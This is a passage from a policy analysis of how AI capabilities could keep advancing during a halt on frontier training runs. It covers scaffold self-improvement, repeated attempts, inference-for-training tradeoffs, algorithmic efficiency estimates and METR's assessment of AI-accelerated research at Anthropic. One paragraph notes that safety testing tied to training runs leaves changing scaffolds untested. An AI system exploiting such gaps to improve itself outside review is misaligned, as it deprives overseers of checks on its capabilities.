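Two more rounds on a new kind of task, which included images and video, raised scores on those tasks by 10.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.0 for GLM-5.3-Flash. But one rule introduced in those rounds made a category of older tasks impossible to complete, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the original benchmarks fell by 2.7 points. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that rewriting a whole scaffold tends to fit it too closely to the tasks at hand, and recommend changing one module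 at a time and testing each change before accepting it.

Companies' safety rules may miss this kind of improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, observe that current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule the tests around training, so a scaffold that changes between training runs goes untested. During a long halt, there would be no training runs to prompt a new test.

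### Many attempts and longer reasoning

A company can also keep the same scaffold and use the chips freed by a halt to make more attempts at each task or to run longer reasoning. Only a restriction on inference, such as the one OpenAI placed on its most capable models in September, would prevent this.

Johan Land, an independent researcher, achieved one of the clearest gains from having models attempt each problem many times. Land's system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), was tested on an older ARC Prize benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Language models generated candidate answers by reasoning in text, by looking at images and by writing code. A judge model then compared the reasoning behind all the candidates in a single prompt. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task, when the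 best single models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Land found that detailed prompt templates and repeated revision made results worse, because the candidates became too similar.

Land's judge could recognise a correct answer that only a minority of the candidates gave. A simple majority vote can't, so it fails whenever most attempts make the same mistake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 programming agents based on Anthropic's Claude models on 55 real software faults. In 42% of the tasks, most of the agents failed, and in at least one, all of them did. The agents all came from one company and differed only modestly, so a vote among more varied agents might do better.

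Repeated attempts increase the number of tasks that a model solves at least once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems from an early version of that benchmark. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so doubling the inference increased the number solved by a third. The second run helps a user only if there is a way to tell which answer is right.

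Extra reasoning time helps less and less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that scores typically level off as thinking time rises. For Astra in the Standard harness, successive steps up from medium effort added 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. In the better harness, there was almost no room for further gains.

Open mathematical problems leave much more room. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the first tests, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none.

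Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Astra solved those two problems every time and three more at least once. Each solution to the additional three cost between $363 and $1,384, above the original $300 limit. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. In total Epoch AI spent over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and the number of problems solved rose from two to five. Because the setup also varied, the extra inference may not account for all of the improvement.

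By 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more inference. Epoch AI complains that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain their mathematical results.

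### The exchange rate between training and inference

Extra inference compute can partly replace extra training compute. The simplest hypothesis, which *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes from earlier work at Epoch AI, is that performance stays the same if a developer doubles training compute and halves inference compute, or the reverse. If it holds, a company that cannot train a model with ten times more compute can get the same performance by using ten times more compute on each answer.

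An experiment with OLMo-2-32B, an openly available model, supports the idea that more inference can make up for some missing training compute. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compares versions of the model saved at different points during pre-training. Adding the word "Wait" to the output of weaker versions made them reason for longer. The more training compute a version had received, the less inference it needed to answer a given number of questions correctly.

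The studies that Davidson and colleagues reviewed suggest that the rate is often worse than one for one. Step-by-step reasoning used about ten times as much inference for a gain of about nine on several tests, although the gain was over 67 on one simple letter puzzle. The LATS agent used 80 times as much for a gain of over 10, and the verifier used 200 times as much for a gain of over 26. AlphaCode, a programming system, needed 1,000 times as many attempts for a gain of over 100. These gains are lower bounds, so the true rates may be somewhat better.

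Developers can substitute inference compute for training compute only up to a point. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a developer can reach the same capability with different mixtures of the two. It cites an estimate that most single techniques can shift compute between them by no more than a factor of 10 to 100.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) contains a formula that makes the limit easier to see. It estimates a model's error L as

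L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, and k the number of attempts at each question. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute is about 6ND and inference compute about 2Nk. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can therefore make twice as many attempts.

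A halt to training fixes N and D for every existing model, so the first three terms stay the same and more attempts can reduce only the last one. The error cannot fall below E + A/N^α + B/D^β, however large k becomes. If the formula is right, the total gain from making more attempts is limited, and each additional attempt adds less than the one before. Cheaper inference lets a company get that gain sooner but doesn't make it larger.

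The formula assumes that someone can identify the good attempts, and extra attempts help much less when nobody can. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference helps more than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks become harder.

Reliable ways to judge results are scarce for the tasks that matter most in research. Tests can check a program and Lean can check a proof, but even checking a proof in Lean takes a lot of work. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to put into Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. In another benchmark, the organisers asked thirty expert referees to judge 39 proofs written in ordinary language. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that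 people would have to repeat this work for every new AI system. For a business plan or a new theory, there may be no reliable check for years.

Cost is the other limit. A larger training run is a large one-time expense that improves every later answer, while extra inference adds to the cost of every task. Land's system, at $39 per puzzle, makes sense for setting a benchmark record but makes very little sense for a customer with a million puzzles. During a halt, extra inference will therefore be used mainly for a few valuable purposes, such as research and cyberattacks, where one success can justify many expensive failures. Giving the average user the same ability would take far more chips.

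### Whether the gains run out

People who expect little residual progress from this source argue that the improvements are soon used up. Several results support them. Davidson and colleagues thought that voting and picking the best of many answers were probably one-time gains, because the techniques are obvious and much better ones may not exist. In Xu's experiment, the four models added much the same few mechanisms, such as cutting long outputs and limiting how long a command could run. Adamczewski and Bloom report that giving a basic agent a persistent memory, the ability to delegate to subagents and a library of mathematics papers made no difference on a benchmark similar to FrontierMath Erdős.

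Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect diminishing gains. If a frozen model has a maximum quality that no scaffold can exceed, the gains from all later changes can add up to no more than the distance to that ceiling, so they must shrink towards zero. But the ceiling is an assumption, and nobody knows how far today's models are from theirs. A better scaffold can also widen the set of things a model can do before it reaches the ceiling, for instance when an agent writes a testing tool and later uses it to check repairs that it could not check before. Steady improvement could therefore last for some time even with the weights frozen.

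Other evidence suggests that gains can continue. The better verifier gave a roughly eightfold gain over an earlier verifier that had already given a gain of more than 26-fold. Xu's original five rounds brought a model level with human engineers, and his two extra rounds still produced large gains because the new tasks involved images, which the old scaffold handled badly. Every new use for a model can expose faults of this kind. His stronger models also gained more than the weaker ones in the first five rounds, which suggests that better models benefit more from improving their own scaffolds, though this evidence comes from only four models and one researcher's experiments.

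Some of a trained model's abilities go unnoticed for months until someone asks the right question. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematics problem, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's scaffold. After Astra solved ten open problems in August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that a problem can be solved is a hint, so these repeats exaggerate what the older models would have found unaided. Still, people had access to these abilities without using them, and a halt would give them more time to look for others.

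The other common objection, that the next model makes such improvements useless, has some support. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored with OpenAI's two settings, although the two scores come from different sets of games. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a strong model did better when it designed its own way of working than when it followed steps set by people, while a medium-strength model did worse. Such human-made structure may lose its value as models improve.

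But the settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol went on to help Astra even more, so memory and summarising did more than make up for one model's weaknesses. The objection is also much weaker during a halt that covers all new training at every company, because no successor can make a good scaffold obsolete until the halt ends.

Models that finished training shortly before the halt are an exception. Shah and Kathrotia note that a scaffold made for one model often stalls or does worse with another, because models use tools differently and fail in different ways. When a company moves its products to a newly trained model, its engineers have to adapt the scaffold again, and the early rounds of that work are likely to bring the largest gains.

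The evidence would be better if someone had kept one frontier model fixed for a long time and tracked its scores as scaffolds improved. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have designed a shorter version of that experiment but have not yet run it. They would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure the gain from each round of revision and the number of tasks the agent can solve within many tries.

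## Algorithmic research without frontier training runs

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute. Researchers multiply a run's training compute by the efficiency gain to get its effective compute. The gains come from better network designs, training methods and data.

Researchers can keep looking for such methods during a halt, even where the gains have to wait until training resumes. It is uncertain how much they would find, because some of the most valuable past methods show their full benefit only in large runs.

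### Estimates of the speed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a threefold yearly efficiency gain from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered the pre-training of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. An Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with newer data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year.

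Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold in the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much a larger run helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The answer depends heavily on k: the Llama 2 family gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across the families the range runs from 1 to 50.

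Using the same calculation, Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if companies kept training new models but stopped making the runs larger. The frontier as a whole advances by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the central figures, progress would continue at slightly more than half the normal pace.

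Matching an existing model's capabilities is easier than reaching them first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, measures how quickly the training compute needed to catch up fell from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, MIRI identified the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

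The rates for single capability levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had inflated the result because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Without those two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about thirteenfold in a year, which still implies that catch-up progress is faster than threefold a year.

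Developers behind the frontier catch up quickly partly because they can train on the output of a stronger model, which developers at the frontier can't do. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The catch-up rate is therefore a poor estimate of how fast the frontier would move during a halt, but a good estimate of how quickly smaller runs could reproduce today's best models.

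| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 (Ho's 2024 study) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Frontier models, mostly pre-training (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| All training, including post-training (newsletter author's best guess) | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 (MIRI) | 16 to 57 times; overall guess 20 | 2 to 200 |

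The intervals are wide because the data are poor. Companies seldom publish their training compute, especially for post-training, and models max out benchmarks before a long trend can be measured. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at the same time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that this assumption could make the estimate up to nine times too fast. The newsletter's author, who worked on that study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

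### Better data and methods that need scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved about a millionfold over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. One of the two explanations in Epoch AI's essay is that much of the progress came from better data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages and now use carefully processed and often synthetic text. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments, and a halt to frontier training runs would not stop this work.

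The other explanation is that a few methods become more valuable as training runs grow, so algorithms appear to improve when runs get larger. If that is the main cause, a halt that stops runs from growing would also end much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, reduced it by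 a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained the networks at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 gained from extra compute at almost the same rate as a modern one. The LSTM gained more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage widened with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

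Another method that depends on scale is the rule for dividing extra compute between network size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of it for a larger network. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The two rules perform about the same in small runs but differently in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the size of a notable training run in 2023, about 10^22 operations. At that size, switching from LSTMs to Transformers was equivalent to using 352 times more compute, adopting the Chinchilla recipe to 3.7 times more, and all the improvements that do not depend on scale to only 2.6 times more. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88% of these nearly twelve doublings of efficiency. At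 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

Because of this dependence on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. If a developer trained ever larger Transformers of one fixed design, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because each larger run widens the Transformer's lead, but their efficiency relative to a slightly simpler Transformer would not grow at all. A halt that froze the size of runs would stop this apparent growth at once, and only new inventions would still count as progress.

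This result has several limitations. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the headline figure is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better if someone spent years tuning them, as researchers did with Transformers. The experiments did not cover better data or reinforcement learning, and the innovations end in 2023. Epoch AI's essay adds that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale. The 88% therefore covers only the pre-training methods that Gundlach and colleagues could count, and the share for current frontier models may be much smaller.

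### Whether researchers can find new methods without large runs

A company under a halt also has to recognise good methods without testing them at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method with large benefits at scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. According to Epoch AI, its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, which stabilises training, helped small networks in 2016 and still helps large ones. Small experiments can also make a method look too good. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

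Past discoveries are more encouraging for researchers with few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the chips. He then asked how many would have been possible under various limits.

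About half of the 36 algorithmic advances would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

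Training the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The method that gains most from scale was thus discovered with little compute, and its advantage over LSTMs was already visible in small models. The Chinchilla recipe is a better example of a discovery that required scale, because later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in his experiments.

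Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few innovations account for most of the gains, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Barnett also included only successful experiments in published papers. Companies also spend compute on ideas that fail and on checking good ideas at larger scale, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about either. However, researchers with limited compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

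The computation used for algorithmic innovations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than a frontier training run used in 2025, so a halt that covers only runs of frontier size would still allow the typical experiment. Barnett concludes that a limit on all use of chips would slow algorithmic research dramatically only if it were very tight.

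### How companies divide their compute

Final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares, the figures were 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

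A halt aimed only at final runs would therefore not affect between 77% and 90% of this compute. The estimates are rough, since Denain and Wu inferred the cost of the final runs from the published details of each model, and the data end in 2025. Reinforcement learning has since grown in scale, which may have raised the share of compute used by final runs.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI leaves out derisking runs, the trial runs that prepare for a final one. Some of these may be very large. If so, a halt on every run above a certain size would stop those as well, and would free more chips than the estimated 9.6%.

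The progress of smaller AI companies is weak evidence of how fast anyone could advance the frontier with far less compute, because these companies can learn from the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on.

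### Labour and compute in research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates the pace of progress to what goes into it. In AI research the main inputs are labour (L), which trained models can partly supply, and research compute (R). A version attributed to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

Doubling both compute and labour doubles the pace. Doubling only compute raises it by about 37%, and doubling only labour by about 46%. METR (2026) guesses that Anthropic's research and development would go twice as fast if its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive and compute stayed the same. This fits the exponents well, since a labour exponent of 0.55 gives a factor of 1.99. The exponents are still guesses, and nobody has measured them directly.

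Suppose a company uses 20% of its research and development compute for final runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, puts training runs at about this share of a leading company's total compute. If a halt stops the final runs and the company moves all of their chips to experiments, research compute rises from 80 units to 100, a factor of 1.25. The pace of algorithmic progress is then multiplied by 1.25^0.45, an increase of about 11%. At OpenAI's 2024 share of 9.6%, the same calculation gives an increase of about 5%.

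So a halt to final runs alone could slightly speed up the search for better algorithms. An 11% faster pace would raise progress from threefold to about 3.4-fold a year. Other changes could easily cancel this gain. If the company also moved a fifth of its researchers to security work, as the companies that paused in 2026 did with some of their staff, the formula gives a pace about 2% lower than before the halt.

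The formula assumes that a company can partly make up for missing compute with more or better labour. Careful researchers can design more informative experiments and choose which ones to run. But the ideas still have to be tested, and if every test needs a fixed amount of compute, extra researchers don't help without extra chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

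Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other. They used a more general formula in which research effort is

[γR^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes a product like the one in Greenblatt's version. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When σ is 0, they are perfect complements, so a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels.

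One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is based on how AI companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and if companies used a lot more compute per employee as a result, the two inputs are probably substitutes. The data consisted of 27 company-year observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The estimated σ was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

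Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Frontier models had grown enormously over the decade, so an experiment at near-frontier scale needed more compute every year. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that labour can't replace experiments at all.

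The table applies three values of σ to changes in research compute. In every case, labour is unchanged, compute has a weight of 0.45 and the two inputs start in balance. All the percentages are calculated from these assumptions.

| Research compute | Perfect complements (σ = 0) | Greenblatt's exponents (σ = 1) | Easy substitutes (σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a quarter | No change | 11% faster | 11% faster |
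| Halves | 50% slower | 27% slower | 24% slower |
| Falls to a tenth | 90% slower | 65% slower | 49% slower |

The choice of σ hardly matters for a halt that stops only final training runs, because the possible gain is between 0% and 11%. It matters a great deal if the halt also removes most of the compute for experiments.

The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts final runs at about a tenth of research and development compute, which would make research compute about nine times as large as final runs. Part of the difference may come from different definitions of training. The assumption most weakens the near-frontier version, because it implies that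 the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

A halt would also change the conditions assumed in the near-frontier version, where each experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. If the largest models stopped growing, the same chips could still run the same number of near-frontier experiments, and new chips would allow more. Algorithmic research could therefore continue at a steady pace during a halt that didn't restrict research compute, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

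### How a fixed compute limit weakens

Some proposals would enforce a halt with a fixed limit on the compute used in any one training run. Algorithmic progress weakens such a limit because a run of the same size produces a more capable model each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, the effective compute of a run at the limit grows tenfold in ln(10)/ln(g) years.

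| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a run at the limit gains a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months |

If a government forbids training runs above 10^26 operations and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit 2.1 years later would match a run of 10^27 operations using the methods available when the law took effect. To keep the limit equally strict, the government would have to lower it to 10^25 by then. A lower limit would also apply to many more companies and universities, and Barnett warns that a state may eventually be unable to monitor all the relevant chips.

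The faster catch-up rates apply while developers are reproducing the abilities of existing larger models, because they can learn from those models. Once runs under the limit have matched the best existing model, developers no longer have a better model to learn from, and the slower frontier rate applies.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the frontier rate itself would fall if runs stopped growing. Apart from the Transformer, the innovations in their calculation together give about a 9.6-fold gain at a 2023-sized budget. A developer who already had the Transformer in 2017, and kept that budget until 2023, would have needed about six years to gain a factor of ten. Adding the highest figures they cite for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens shortens this to about three and a half years. The calculation leaves out post-training and any future invention as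 important as the Transformer, so it is closer to a slow case than to a forecast.

Comparing two actual models gives a faster rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's essay estimates from this comparison that progress was two- to fivefold a year, which would give a factor of ten in 1.4 to 3.3 years. The small model may have learned partly from larger ones. Developers could still train small models this way during a halt, because the larger models would still exist.

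## Trained models used as AI researchers

AI models now do some of the work of finding better algorithms. During a training halt, a company can keep using its existing models to write research code and run experiments, unless the halt also covers their internal use. How much this weakens the halt depends on how much the models speed up research today and whether their help can keep growing once the models stop improving.

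### What the models do and what people still do

Writing code is the most widespread use. At Anthropic, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May, while engineers directed and reviewed the work.

Suppose a researcher at Arden, the imaginary company, suspects that a network learns more efficiently if it sees the hardest examples last. She describes the idea to a model, which writes the code, starts ten small training runs with different settings, restarts the ones that crash and has a chart ready the next morning. The researcher still has to think of the idea and decide whether a small gain on a small network justifies a larger test. Models can also rewrite the software that spreads a large run over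 thousands of chips, so that the chips spend less time idle.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

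OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026) it defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal, a model that can itself advance deep learning and alignment, has a target date of March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

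Open-ended research is harder for the models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. The study covered only two cases, and by autumn the companies were using stronger models internally. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) similarly interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat over the year.

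### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

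Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute by type of work, headcount, code counts, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on what the models had contributed on their own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

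METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company cut most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on the redacted evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

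METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The table compares this result with the other estimates. Anthropic's own estimates come from system cards, which are documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

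| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR staff's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
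| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |

The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within METR's main method. The wider range covers METR's other analyses of the benchmarks, and its lower end is almost no acceleration.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may understate how good its models were, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would inflate the earlier trend for the industry and make 1.4 too low. The difference matters for a halt by all companies, because a company partly catching up with its rivals can speed up without the frontier speeding up.

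METR said its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. So outsiders cannot check the part of the data that best supports a lasting acceleration.

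METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and because causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR assumed. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement within the team. But METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on training compute to make a marked acceleration unlikely, and most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data.

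### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

For this to be true, AI must have roughly doubled the pace of research. If the earlier pace of progress is set at 1, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply that growth in training compute supplied 0.4 of it and research the other 0.6. If the total has since doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, research now supplies 1.6. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1.0, so research would supply 0.8 without it. On Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the pace of research takes researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive, if research compute stayed the same.

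*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that research compute probably increased. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. Researchers who can code an idea in an hour have many more ideas to test, and a company that does not give them more chips wastes part of the gain. Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion to the help from AI.

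If labour and research compute both grow by a factor K, the pace in Greenblatt's formula grows by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that growth and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

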